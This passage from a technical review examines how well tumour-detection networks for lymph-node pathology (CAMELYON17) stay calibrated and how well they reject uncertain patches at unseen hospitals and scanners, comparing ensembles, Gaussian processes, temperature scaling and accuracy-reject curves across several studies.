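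Papers also differ in how they combine slides. Most pool all test patches, which lets errors on different slides cancel out. If a detector has a confidence of 0.8 on every patch of two equally large slides and is right on 70% of one and 90% of the other, the pooled ECE is 0 although each slide's ECE is 0.1. Mehrtens and colleagues instead compute the ECE for each slide and report the median. This avoids the cancellation and keeps one odd slide from dominating, but it can also hide a failure on a single slide. If nine slides have an ECE of 0.02 and a tenth has 0.40, the median is 0.02.

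ECE also depends on the mix of patches, so comparisons are safest within one paper. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a detector that is overconfident in every bin cannot have an ECE for the predicted class above its error rate. Mehrtens and colleagues tested on all the tissue they extracted, most of it normal, and in one of their experiments a plain network was right on about 98% of patches. Overconfidence alone could then raise the ECE to only about 0.02. On the balanced patches of CAMELYON17-WILDS, where error rates of 15% or 30% are common, it could raise the ECE to 0.15 or 0.30.

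### Early results at unseen hospitals

One of the first direct tests gave an encouraging answer. Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020), in *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, trained detectors on lymph-node slides from six hospitals, the five in CAMELYON17 and one more. They tested them on CAMELYON16 slides from two of the training hospitals, on 135 slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, and on 81 lymph-node slides from patients with colon cancer. The table gives the ECE:

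| Method | Training hospitals | New hospital | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.118 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.075 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.133 |
| Mixup | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.097 |

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.

For all four methods, the ECE was lower at the new hospital than at the familiar ones. Accuracy was higher there too, at 94.3% against 90.5% for the single network, so the new hospital's slides were probably easier. Training on six hospitals, rather than the three in the WILDS split, may also have helped by exposing the networks to more variation. The deep ensemble had the lowest ECE on every test set. On colon cancer all the methods became overconfident, but those slides also came from another new hospital, so the type of cancer may not be the only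 cause. Thagaard and colleagues concluded that such algorithms were ready for clinical use with reliable uncertainty estimates, provided that users kept to the organ and disease in the training data, but a single external hospital is weak evidence for that.

Mehrtens and colleagues found that calibration got worse at new hospitals with a familiar scanner type (their weak shift), and much worse when the scanner was new as well (their strong shift). The table gives the median ECE over slides:

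| Method | Weak shift, training hospitals | Weak shift, new hospitals | Strong shift, training hospitals | Strong shift, new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0259 | 0.0315 | 0.0175 | 0.0378 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0218 | 0.0308 | 0.0142 | 0.0385 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0215 | 0.0318 | 0.0139 | 0.0470 |
| Dropout ensemble | 0.0240 | 0.0315 | 0.0139 | 0.0447 |
| Variational inference | 0.0208 | 0.0319 | 0.0171 | 0.0493 |
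| Variational ensemble | 0.0204 | 0.0321 | 0.0165 | 0.0608 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.0186 | 0.0303 | 0.0162 | 0.0582 |
| Augmentation ensemble | 0.0193 | 0.0292 | 0.0161 | 0.0570 |

Under the strong shift, the calibration error more than doubled for every method. At the new hospitals, the plain network and its ensemble were better calibrated than the methods designed to express uncertainty.

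The paper's text does not always match its numbers. The text describes the plain network and its ensemble as best under both shifts, but both versions of test-time augmentation have a slightly lower calibration error under the weak shift. The conclusion says that ensembling improves calibration at new hospitals, but two of the four ensembles have a higher error under the strong shift than the single model they build on. The conclusion also says that no method reliably improved calibration under domain shift, which fits the numbers better.

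The paper also ranks the eight methods with each hospital held out in turn. The plain network had the lowest ECE at centres 0 and 4 but came seventh at centre 2, the WILDS test hospital. The variational ensemble came first at centre 2 and last at centres 3 and 4. So a ranking from one held-out hospital is a poor guide to which method will be calibrated at another.

Wrong training labels can worsen calibration without much reducing accuracy. When Mehrtens and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the training labels, the plain network still classified 95.6% of the test patches correctly, but its ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.268. The network probably became underconfident because even obvious tumour patches were labelled "tumour" only three times in four. Flipping only labels at tumour edges, a more realistic error, raised the ECE to 0.047. Some of the miscalibration in any CAMELYON17 model may therefore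 come from inaccurate tumour outlines.

### Calibration at several training hospitals as a test of features

Calibration can also help indicate whether a model will work elsewhere. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns each patient in a group a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier probably relies on something whose link to the illness differs between hospitals, such as marks that technicians leave on X-rays. If 90% are ill at both, its features have the same link to the illness at both hospitals, which gives more reason to expect that link to hold at a third.

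A model that states 90% confidence but is right 85% of the time at one hospital and 95% at another can look calibrated when their data are pooled. Wald and colleagues therefore require calibration at each training hospital separately. They study a simplified setting in which the features follow bell curves and the classifier is a weighted sum. In this setting, they prove that if s of the features have an unstable link to the label, a classifier calibrated at more than 2s hospitals that differ sufficiently from each other must give all s features a weight of zero.

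The condition is hard to meet. With the three training hospitals in WILDS, the proof covers only one unstable feature, while a stain or scanner can affect hundreds of the numbers inside a network. Wald and colleagues treat the proof as motivation, not as a justification for real networks.

They then tested the idea on CAMELYON17-WILDS in two ways. One applied isotonic regression to the outputs of a trained network, using validation patches from several hospitals. The other retrained the network's last layers with a penalty for calibration error at each training hospital. Accuracy at the test hospital, with the standard deviation over four runs in brackets, was:

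| Training method | Original | Isotonic regression | Calibration penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.7% (14.4) | 71.2% (8.9) | 75.8% (4.9) |
| CORAL | 72.4% (4.4) | 76.0% (5.4) | 80.0% (3.9) |
| IRM | 70.9% (6.8) | 73.3% (6.6) | 74.0% (6.1) |

Accuracy rose in every row, and with the penalty the runs also varied less. But four runs are few for networks this unstable. The average for plain training has a standard error of 14.4 / √4 = 7.2 points, so its gain of 9 points could be partly luck. At the test hospital, the experiment measured accuracy but not calibration. It supports using calibration at the training hospitals to choose between models, but doesn't show that the chosen model's probabilities are right at the new hospital.

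### Twenty hospital pairs with foundation models

*PRISM* measured calibration between hospitals for eight pretrained models, seven made for pathology plus CLIP. For each of the 20 directed pairs of CAMELYON17 hospitals, it trained logistic regression on a model's features at the source hospital and tested it at the target hospital. The training sets ranged from 140 patches, 1% of those available, to all 14,000. The benchmark used equal numbers of tumour and normal patches throughout, because a change in the share of tumour patches alone would alter the ECE.

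More training patches from the source hospital usually improved calibration at the target. Target ECE fell by 0.149 on average, and it rose with more patches in only 10 of the 160 combinations of model and hospital pair. Eight of those 10 involved CLIP, the model whose rankings transferred worst between hospitals.

To see whether poor transfer explains the exceptions, PRISM added 32 combinations from much harder transfers, in which the meaning of the labels changes too. One of these trains a classifier to tell two kinds of colon polyp apart and then tests it on lymph-node tumours. The table groups all 192 combinations by their AUROC on the target data:

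| AUROC on the target | Combinations | Target ECE rises | Average change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | 16 | 14 | +0.081 |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 17 | 15 | +0.089 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 7 | 6 | +0.110 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 13 | 1 | −0.074 |
| Above 0.95 | 139 | 2 | −0.172 |

The effect of extra training data changes direction near an AUROC of 0.85. This is probably because PRISM kept logistic regression's penalty on large weights at the same strength throughout. With 140 patches, the penalty keeps all probabilities near 0.5, but with 14,000 the data outweigh it and the probabilities spread towards 0 and 1. Suppose this raises the average confidence from 0.60 to 0.95. If the classifier transfers well and is right on 98% of the target patches, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.38 to 0.03, but if it transfers poorly and is right on only 55%, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.40.

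The value of 0.85 is not a general threshold, because only eight of the 160 hospital combinations fall below it, and all eight use CLIP. The ranking by ECE also depends on the fixed penalty. On three other datasets, changing the penalty's strength barely altered which models had the best AUROC, but the new order by ECE was unrelated to the original one. PRISM is therefore weak evidence about which foundation model is best calibrated. A hospital without labels also cannot calculate its AUROC, so it cannot tell whether it is above or below 0.85.

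Temperature scaling at the source hospital carried over fairly well to the target. PRISM fitted each temperature on 3,000 source patches and applied it at the target, where it made the ECE worse in 16% of cases, compared with 61% in the transfers with changed labels. A 16% failure rate is tolerable for a research average, but a hospital without labels can't tell whether scaling has made its own ECE worse.

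Calibration depended more on the target hospital than on the source hospital. Averaged over the models, the ECE had a standard deviation of 0.043 across target hospitals and 0.020 across source hospitals. The standard deviation of AUROC was 0.008 in both cases. These figures are rough because there are only five hospitals, but they suggest that good calibration at one outside hospital is weak evidence of good calibration at another, even when the model ranks patches very well at both.

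### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

The sharpest example of that split comes from the official WILDS test hospital. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* compared the two Gaussian-process classifiers described earlier, one that samples from the posterior and one that uses the variational approximation. It also tested a small neural network on the same Phikon features and a U-Net, a common medical image network, which learned directly from the pixels. All four trained on the three WILDS training hospitals:

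| Classifier | ECE | NLL | Tumour patches missed | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Gaussian process | 0.021 | 0.183 | 3.1% | 97.3% | 0.992 |
| Variational Gaussian process | 0.173 | 0.323 | 30.4% | 84.8% | 0.994 |
| Small network on Phikon features | 0.189 | 1.402 | 37.7% | 81.1% | 0.956 |
| U-Net on pixels | 0.092 | 0.505 | 21.7% | 81.7% | 0.893 |

The variational classifier has the highest AUROC in the table, but it misses 30.4% of the tumour patches. Half of the test patches contain tumour, so these misses alone lower accuracy from 100% to the 84.8% in the table. Almost all of its errors are therefore missed tumours rather than false alarms. At this hospital, the classifier ranks patches nearly perfectly, but its tumour probabilities are consistently too low.

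A lower cut-off would recover most of the lost accuracy, which temperature scaling could not do. If the scores of tumour and normal patches followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.994 would allow an accuracy of about 96% at the best cut-off. Someone who saw only the AUROC would not suspect a problem.

The small network has a respectable AUROC of 0.956, but its confident errors raise its NLL to 1.402, about twice the 0.69 of a model that always outputs 0.5.

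A change of scanner alone can disturb the probabilities. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned the same 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on five machines, so the tissue and stain were identical in every version. Two were Hamamatsu NanoZoomer XRs, the scanner model Utrecht used for CAMELYON17, and one was a Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, the model LabPON used. The team trained classifiers on American slides, using features from 14 pretrained models, to predict tumour grade and the receptors that guide treatment.

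AUROC stayed largely the same across scanners, but calibration changed, and none of the 14 models was reliably robust. The same slide could get a different probability depending on the scanner, so a cut-off chosen for one scanner may be wrong for another. The models made predictions about whole slides of breast tumours, whereas CAMELYON17 models classify patches of lymph node, so the size of the effect may be different there.

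### Better features or better inference

The sampled Gaussian process may have a low ECE because Phikon's features change so little between hospitals that a reasonable classifier stays calibrated, or because the sampling represents uncertainty more accurately than other methods do.

Good features are not enough to ensure good calibration. Three classifiers that used the same Phikon features had ECEs of 0.021, 0.173 and 0.189. The U-Net, which used no pretrained features, ranked patches worse than all three but was better calibrated than two of them.

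That seems to favour inference, and the paper suggests that the variational method underestimates the spread of plausible scores and so becomes overconfident. But spread alone cannot explain the results. If a patch's distribution of scores is roughly symmetric, widening it pulls the predicted probability towards 0.5 but never past it. A tumour patch at 0.10 might rise to 0.30, and the classifier would still miss it. The sampled version missed 3.1% of tumour patches instead of 30.4%, so its distributions must also have different centres. The inference method could have moved them, but so could the variational version's set-up, which used 512 representative patches instead of 200 and adjusted both the patches and the length-scale during training.

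The neural networks are an even weaker comparison. The paper trained each of them only once, but ran each Gaussian process five times, and accuracy at this hospital is known to vary widely between runs. It stopped training the small network and the U-Net when validation AUROC peaked, and AUROC measures how well a model ranks patches, not whether its probabilities are right. It also describes no temperature scaling for the networks. Fitting a temperature might have brought the small network closer on ECE and NLL, but the network would still have missed 37.7% of the tumour patches.

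*PRISM* provides some evidence that features affect calibration. It used logistic regression with a fixed penalty for all eight models, and those whose features transferred better between CAMELYON17 hospitals tended to improve more in calibration with extra training data (a rank correlation of −0.65 between AUROC and the trend in ECE). But the fixed penalty affects how confident each classifier is, and replacing logistic regression with a small neural network noticeably changed the calibration ranking on the paper's other datasets.

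Roschewitz and colleagues provide broader evidence for pretraining. They trained 420 models on eight image datasets, including CAMELYON17-WILDS, starting some from random weights and others from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2. The pretrained ones were better calibrated under domain shift whichever correction the researchers applied afterwards. In a further test, the researchers traced this benefit to the pretraining rather than the models' larger size. They retrained these models in full for each task, whereas Phikon's features stayed fixed.

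Most plausibly, good features make calibration at a new hospital possible, and the classifier on top determines whether a model achieves it. It is still unclear exactly what the sampled Gaussian process gets right. To find out, researchers would need to test both inference methods with the same representative patches and length-scale, on features from several foundation models, holding out each of the five hospitals in turn.

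### Preparing for a shift without data from the new hospital

A developer can also make a detector more cautious before it is used outside the training hospitals. For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, when they fitted the temperature. The number of photographs was about 10% of the number of labelled images. Adding them improved calibration under shift on all eight datasets, and ordinary temperature scaling with the added photographs did at least as well as a recent method designed for shifted data.

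The photographs presumably work by raising the temperature, since no confident answer about them can be right. Suppose a detector has a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 95% of patches at the training hospitals but on 80% at a new one. A temperature of 1.5 lowers its confidence to 0.88. This shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy at the new hospital from 0.15 to 0.08, but makes the detector underconfident by 0.07 at the training hospitals, where the two used to match. Roschewitz and colleagues observed this trade-off on several datasets, including CAMELYON17.

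Training can also make a network less confident. Label smoothing replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme ones, here 0.975 and 0.025, and entropy regularisation rewards less certain outputs. Without later correction, networks trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets. After a correction such as temperature scaling, the choice of training method no longer made a consistent difference.

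For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues got the best calibration under shift by fitting a temperature for each network separately and then averaging the predictions. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree, which they tend to do more often on unfamiliar images. Fitting a temperature after averaging can undo some of that reduction, because it restores the confidence that was right at the training hospitals. Adding texture photographs often made ensembles worse, including on CAMELYON17. Averaging pretrained networks, each with its own temperature, gave the best results overall.

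## Checking whether the uncertain cases are the wrong ones

A detector with badly calibrated probabilities can still be useful if it is least confident where it is wrong. Suppose its confidence is 0.99 on every patch it classifies correctly and 0.95 on every patch it gets wrong. A confidence of 0.95 is far too high for the wrong patches, but a laboratory that sends every patch below 0.97 to a pathologist would still catch all the errors, because they all score lower than the correct classifications.

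In selective prediction, a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. Koh and colleagues suggest that pathologists could take over the patches a CAMELYON17 model declines. They argue that a model that does badly overall at a new hospital might still be accurate on the patches that most resemble its training data.

### The accuracy-reject curve and its upper limit

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The classifier h(x) predicts a label for patch x, and the score g(x), usually the model's confidence, ranks patches by how much to trust that label. The model answers if g(x) is at least a threshold τ and rejects the patch otherwise. Raising τ rejects more patches, and an accuracy-reject curve plots the accuracy on the remaining patches against the share rejected.

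Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 patches, gets 200 of them wrong and rejects 200. Its accuracy on the other 800 depends on how many errors are among the rejected patches:

| Order of rejection | Errors rejected | Errors remaining | Accuracy on the remaining 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 | 160 | 80% |
| Catches half the errors | 100 | 100 | 87.5% |
| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect order gives the oracle curve, the best that any score could achieve for a detector with this accuracy. If the detector is right on a share a of all patches and rejects a share r, the oracle accuracy is

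a / (1 − r), up to a maximum of 1

If accuracy starts at a = 0.8, rejecting 10% of patches can raise it to at most 0.8 / 0.9 = 89%, and rejecting 20% can raise it to 100%.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. Random rejection gives an area of a, and the oracle gives a × (1 − ln a). For the detector above, these areas are 0.80 and 0.979. The area therefore depends on both accuracy and the quality of the ordering. A detector that is right on 95% of patches and rejects at random has an area of 0.95. The detector above could beat that only with a nearly perfect ordering.

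Two other measures separate ordering from accuracy more cleanly. One is the AUROC for errors, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The other is the normalised gain, the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. If the rejected share r of the patches contains a share s of the errors, the normalised gain is

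1 − (1 − s) / (1 − r)

It is 0 for random rejection, where s equals r, and 1 if the model rejects every error. In the middle row of the table, it is 1 − 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.375.

A real detector may be unable to reach the oracle curve however good its score is. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 patches are clear-cut and the detector gets them all right. The other 400 lie on tumour edges, where the hand-drawn outline is so arbitrary that any prediction has a 50% chance of matching the label. The detector again makes 200 errors. With 200 rejections, the best that any score computed from the image can do is reject half of the edge patches, which leaves 700 correct answers out of 800, or 87.5%.

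Rabanser and Papernot formalise this by bounding the distance to the oracle curve with a sum of five terms:

- Label noise: some patches have no predictable label.
- Approximation error: the classifier differs from the best possible one.
- Ranking error: the score keeps some patches that the classifier is less likely to get right than others it rejects.
- Sampling noise: the test set is finite.
- A remainder for imperfect training and domain shift.

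The sampling term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent test patches, so it stays large in CAMELYON17, which has few test slides.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking error here, because with two classes it never changes the order of a single network's confidences. The network's accuracy-reject curve is exactly the same before and after. With more classes the order can change slightly. In experiments by Rabanser and Papernot on photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly moved the curve towards the oracle, while deep ensembles moved it the most. They also describe how to test for avoidable ranking error by training a second model to predict where the first one is wrong. If the second model orders the errors better than the first model's confidence does, the confidence doesn't reflect all the available information.

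### Eight methods on CAMELYON17

Mehrtens and colleagues, whose calibration results appeared in the previous section, ran the reference experiment on rejection at new hospitals. They trained a ResNet-34, a medium-sized image network, with each of the eight methods listed there, using five seeds for each. From each run they kept the version with the highest accuracy on validation patches from the training hospitals. The new hospitals used a type of scanner seen in training under the weak shift and a new type under the strong shift.

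Because most of the test patches were normal, their curves use balanced accuracy, here the average of the accuracy on tumour patches and the accuracy on normal ones. They sorted patches by confidence and rejected the least confident first. The areas under the curves, averaged over the five seeds, were:

| Method | Weak shift, training hospitals | Weak shift, new hospitals | Strong shift, training hospitals | Strong shift, new hospitals |
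|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.940 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.964 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.912 | 0.947 | 0.886 | 0.961 |
| Dropout ensemble | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.963 |
| Variational inference | 0.916 | 0.947 | 0.895 | 0.964 |
| Variational ensemble | 0.918 | 0.946 | 0.896 | 0.974 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.961 |
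| Augmentation ensemble | 0.905 | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.955 |

The oracle formula above applies to plain accuracy, so it does not give the upper limit for these areas.

Performance at the training hospitals was a poor predictor of performance at the new ones. Under the strong shift, the augmentation ensemble ranked first at the training hospitals but seventh at the new ones, while the variational ensemble rose from sixth to first. The rank correlation between performance at the two groups of hospitals is −0.52. Under the weak shift it is about zero, but the differences at the training hospitals were small compared with the variation between runs, so that ranking was mostly noise. At the new hospitals under the strong shift, the variational ensemble scored 0.974 and the single network 0.940, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

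Ranking the methods by calibration reversed the extremes. At the new hospitals under the strong shift, the single network was the best calibrated but had the smallest area, while the variational ensemble was the worst calibrated but had the largest.

Balanced accuracy rose fastest as the first patches were rejected, and the gains often slowed at a rejection rate of about 20%. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest that rejecting the least certain fifth may be enough in many cases. This fits their finding that many uncertain patches lie at tumour edges, because once those are gone, more of what remains is errors the model made with confidence. On a slide with 100,000 patches of tissue, however, a fifth is still 20,000 patches to review.

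For most methods, balanced accuracy kept rising as the model rejected more patches, but test-time augmentation was an exception. At the training hospitals under the weak shift, the augmentation ensemble's balanced accuracy did not rise steadily. At the new hospitals, test-time augmentation stopped improving once it had rejected half of the patches. Balanced accuracy can fall when a model rejects tumour patches it had classified correctly. If a detector finds 80 of 100 tumour patches and then rejects 60 of those 80, it has found only 20 of the 40 that remain.

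Mehrtens and colleagues also sorted patches by the variance between predictions instead of by the confidence of the averaged prediction. The areas were slightly smaller on average. For the augmentation ensemble at centre 2, the WILDS test hospital, the area dropped from 0.884 to 0.861. The variance is low on patches where all the predictions are close to 0.5, but many of those are errors too.

The results changed again when Mehrtens and colleagues trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth. The variational ensemble had the largest area at centre 2 but the smallest at centre 0. The single network had the best average rank across the five test hospitals, 2.4, ahead of the deep ensemble at 3.2, and Monte Carlo dropout had the worst at 6.8. The deep ensemble beat the single network at only two of the five hospitals, although the paper recommends ensembles. Ranks don't show the size of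 the differences, which may have been small. Still, the advantage of ensembles under the strong shift does not seem to hold once the training data include more hospitals and scanners.

### Why the new hospitals scored higher

Every method in the table has a larger area at the new hospitals than at the training hospitals, under both shifts.

Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to centre 3 in the weak shift and centre 4 in the strong shift having slides with an unusual amount of tumour. These slides produce many patches made up entirely of tumour, on which the networks are most confident, and relatively few edge patches. Under the strong shift, every method did have a larger area at centre 4 than at centre 2. The single network, for example, had 0.954 at centre 4, 0.893 at centre 2 and 0.906 at the training hospitals.

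Large tumours at centre 4 cannot fully explain this, because five of the eight methods also scored higher at centre 2 than at the training hospitals. The six slides held back from the training hospitals were probably difficult as well.

Pooling the patches also gives large tumours more weight. Suppose a detector finds 950 of the 1,000 tumour patches on one slide and 8 of the 20 on another. It finds 94% of the pooled tumour patches, but its average over the two slides is 67.5%. Mehrtens and colleagues pooled the patches for their accuracy-reject curves. When they instead took the median of each slide's balanced accuracy, without rejection, every method did worse at the new hospitals. The single network fell from 85.5% to 69.6% under the weak shift and from 80.2% to 74.0% under the strong shift. A network's measured performance at a new hospital therefore depends on whether each patch or each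 slide counts equally.

Sorting the patches of two hospitals together can also make the curve look better than it should. If a detector is less accurate and less confident at one hospital, most of the rejected patches will come from there. Accuracy on the remaining patches then rises partly because more of them come from the easier hospital, even if confidence is a poor guide to errors within each hospital.

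### An earlier test at a Swedish hospital

Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, avoided the area's dependence on accuracy by reporting the AUROC for errors. They trained five ResNet-18 networks on CAMELYON16 slides from two Dutch hospitals. They then tested them on about 41,000 patches from other slides in that collection and about 39,000 patches from 114 slides from a Swedish hospital. With a cut-off of 0.5, a single network was right on 91.4% of the Dutch patches and 91.8% of the Swedish ones, so the change of hospital cost it no accuracy. The AUROC for errors was:

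| Uncertainty score | Dutch slides | Swedish slides |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, confidence | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble, average prediction | 0.818 | 0.791 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.828 | 0.769 |
| Test-time augmentation, average prediction | 0.807 | 0.788 |
| Test-time augmentation, mutual information | 0.816 | 0.768 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, average prediction | 0.626 | 0.622 |

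All the scores became somewhat less informative at the new hospital. The ensemble's advantage over plain confidence was small in both places. Mutual information, the best score before the shift, was worse than plain confidence after it. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues concluded that plain confidence was an appealing alternative to the methods that need more computation.

The Swedish comparison of scores needs some caution, though. The study also used the entropy of the average prediction, which with two classes must rank patches in the same order as the average prediction itself, so the two scores should have identical AUROCs. They do on the Dutch slides, but on the Swedish slides their AUROCs for the deep ensemble are 0.766 and 0.791. The Swedish figures must therefore contain an inconsistency, which may also affect those for mutual information.

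According to the abstract, uncertainty detected 70 to 90% of errors, but the results in that range are AUROCs. The share of errors a detector catches depends on how many patches it rejects, so an AUROC of 0.79 does not mean that it catches 79% of them. At that AUROC, if the uncertainties of errors and correct predictions follow bell curves of equal width, rejecting a fifth of the Swedish patches would catch about 57% of the errors. Accuracy would rise from 92% on all the patches to about 96% on those that remain.

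A higher AUROC for errors can also come from a less accurate tumour classifier. When Pocevičiūtė and colleagues raised the cut-off for tumour from 0.5 to 0.9, the single network's accuracy on the Swedish slides fell to 88.9%, but its AUROC for errors rose to 0.850. The higher cut-off creates new errors among tumour patches with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9. Many of these patches have probabilities close to 0.5, where the uncertainty score is highest, so the errors are easy to identify.

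The type of cancer mattered more than the hospital. The deep ensemble's uncertainty was less useful for identifying errors on patches with lobular carcinoma, which often spreads as scattered cells, than on patches with ductal carcinoma, the most common type. Its AUROC for errors was 0.678 on lobular patches and 0.842 on ductal patches. The single network was also less accurate on lobular patches, at 82.3% compared with 93.9%.

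### Two credal studies under the strong shift

Two later studies returned to the strong shift to test credal ensembles, which report a range of tumour probabilities. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues trained deep ensembles of five networks by the procedure of Mehrtens and colleagues, then trained a single network to reproduce each ensemble's range. The areas under the balanced accuracy-reject curves, averaged over five runs, were:

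| Model and score | Training hospitals | New hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.974 | 0.959 |
| Deep ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.977 | 0.966 |
| Single credal network, epistemic uncertainty | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| Single credal network, total uncertainty | 0.977 | 0.971 |

At the new hospitals, the single credal network did 0.005 better on total uncertainty than the ensemble it had learned from. The gain is larger than variation between runs would explain, but it is small and comes from only one split of the hospitals. The table cannot show whether it came from a better ordering of the cases or from higher accuracy.

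Here the areas are smaller at the new hospitals than at the training hospitals, while Mehrtens and colleagues found the reverse. For the deep ensemble, the area here falls from 0.977 at the training hospitals to 0.966 at the new ones, while theirs rises from 0.918 to 0.964. The two studies nearly agree at the new hospitals but differ at the training hospitals, probably because they tested on different patches there. Whether rejection appears better or worse at a new hospital can thus depend on which patches from the training hospitals are used for comparison.

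Wang, Faza and colleagues tested the ensemble whose members train on different shares of the hardest examples. They trained on 383,406 patches, tested on 255,968 from the two new hospitals, and rejected patches by the width of the probability range. Their method had a better rejection curve than a deep ensemble. It also did better when they plotted the normalised gain, so the improvement did not come only from higher accuracy before rejection.

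They also tested an older method, the credal deep ensemble, in which each network directly outputs lower and upper limits for the probability. Its accuracy fell as it rejected more patches, which is worse than random rejection, which would have left accuracy unchanged. Its ranges were narrow overall and hardly differed in width between right and wrong predictions.

The comparison by Wang, Faza and colleagues ranks patches by disagreement between networks and leaves out a simple competitor, an ensemble that uses ordinary confidence. In the 2025 experiment, the deep ensemble rejected errors better with its total uncertainty than with disagreement alone, so the new method's lead over such an ensemble may be smaller.

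### How rejection can help and still fall short

Mehrtens and colleagues concluded that rejecting the most uncertain patches reliably raises accuracy, including at new hospitals. Rabanser and Papernot concluded that under domain shift, rejection no longer isolates the easy cases and models become confidently wrong. They tested CAMELYON17-WILDS, where the only shift was a change of hospital, and artificially distorted data with several degrees of shift. They found that the accuracy-reject curve moved further below the oracle curve as the shift grew.

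Both findings can be true of the same detector. In this example, it classifies 1,000 patches at each hospital and rejects 200:

| | Training hospital | New hospital, same share of errors caught | New hospital, smaller share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before rejection | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 160 | 100 |
| Accuracy before rejection | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy after rejection | 98.75% | 95% | 87.5% |
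| Distance below the oracle | 1.25 points | 5 points | 12.5 points |
| Normalised gain | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

In the last column, rejection raises accuracy by 7.5 points, twice the gain at the training hospital. But the distance to the oracle is ten times as large as at the training hospital, and accuracy after rejection is still lower than the training hospital's accuracy without rejection. The gain and the distance therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether rejection succeeded.

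In the middle column, the detector catches 80% of errors at both hospitals, but the distance grows fourfold because there are four times as many errors. A growing distance therefore does not prove that the uncertainty has become less informative. To check whether it has, researchers need the normalised gain or the AUROC for errors at both hospitals, as well as the curves.

On these datasets, rejecting the patches with the lowest ordinary confidence scores usually raised accuracy at new hospitals, often about as well as more elaborate methods did. This does not hold for every uncertainty score, as the falling curve of the credal deep ensemble shows.

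### Why a threshold may not transfer

The curves of Mehrtens and colleagues and the two credal studies come from sorting the new hospital's own patches. A laboratory that installs a detector more often gets a fixed threshold, chosen on labelled patches from the training hospitals. Koh and colleagues warn that the rejection rate is hard to keep at the intended level under domain shift. Suppose a developer finds that a confidence threshold of 0.9 rejects 10% of patches and leaves an error rate of 2%, then installs the detector at two new hospitals:

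| Per 1,000 patches | Training hospital | New hospital, low confidence | New hospital, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| Accepted | 900 | 500 | 950 |
| Errors among accepted patches | 18 | 10 | 190 |
| Error rate on accepted patches | 2% | 2% | 20% |

At the hospital where the model has low confidence, the accepted answers are as reliable as before, but the pathologists have five times as much work. Where the model has high confidence, their workload is half what it was before, and one in five accepted answers is wrong. Without labels, people could easily mistake the lower workload for a good sign.

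A threshold can fail in this way even if confidence ranks the patches perfectly. Suppose a hospital's stain lowers the detector's predicted tumour probability to 0.10 for every tumour patch and 0.02 for every normal one. The detector labels all of them "normal", with a confidence of 0.90 when it is wrong and 0.98 when it is right. If half of the patches contain tumour, rejecting the less confident half removes every error, so the accuracy-reject curve looks excellent. But a confidence threshold of 0.8 carried over from the training hospital rejects nothing, and the detector misses every tumour patch.

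This example also shows that accuracy is a limited measure of rejection. After the detector rejects the half of the patches with lower confidence, its accuracy on the rest is 100%, but only because they are all normal. Anyone judging a detector therefore needs to know how many tumour patches it rejects and how many of the remaining tumour patches it misses.

The mix of patches changes the result too, even when the images look the same. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of normal patches and gets 1% of those wrong, and accepts 70% of tumour patches and gets 10% of those wrong. With equal numbers of both, it rejects 17.5% of patches and has an error rate of 4.8% on the rest. If only 1% of patches contain tumour, it rejects about 5% and has an error rate of about 1.1%. The detector still misses one in ten of the tumour patches it accepts, although the lower error rate makes it look better.

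A threshold can also go out of date at the hospital where staff chose it. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that confidence estimates drift over time. A laboratory can keep the rejection rate, and so the pathologists' workload, steady without labels by ranking its own recent patches and always rejecting the tenth with the lowest confidence. But the error rate among the accepted patches remains unknown until someone labels a sample of them.

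## Prediction sets, audits and corrections that use data from the new hospital

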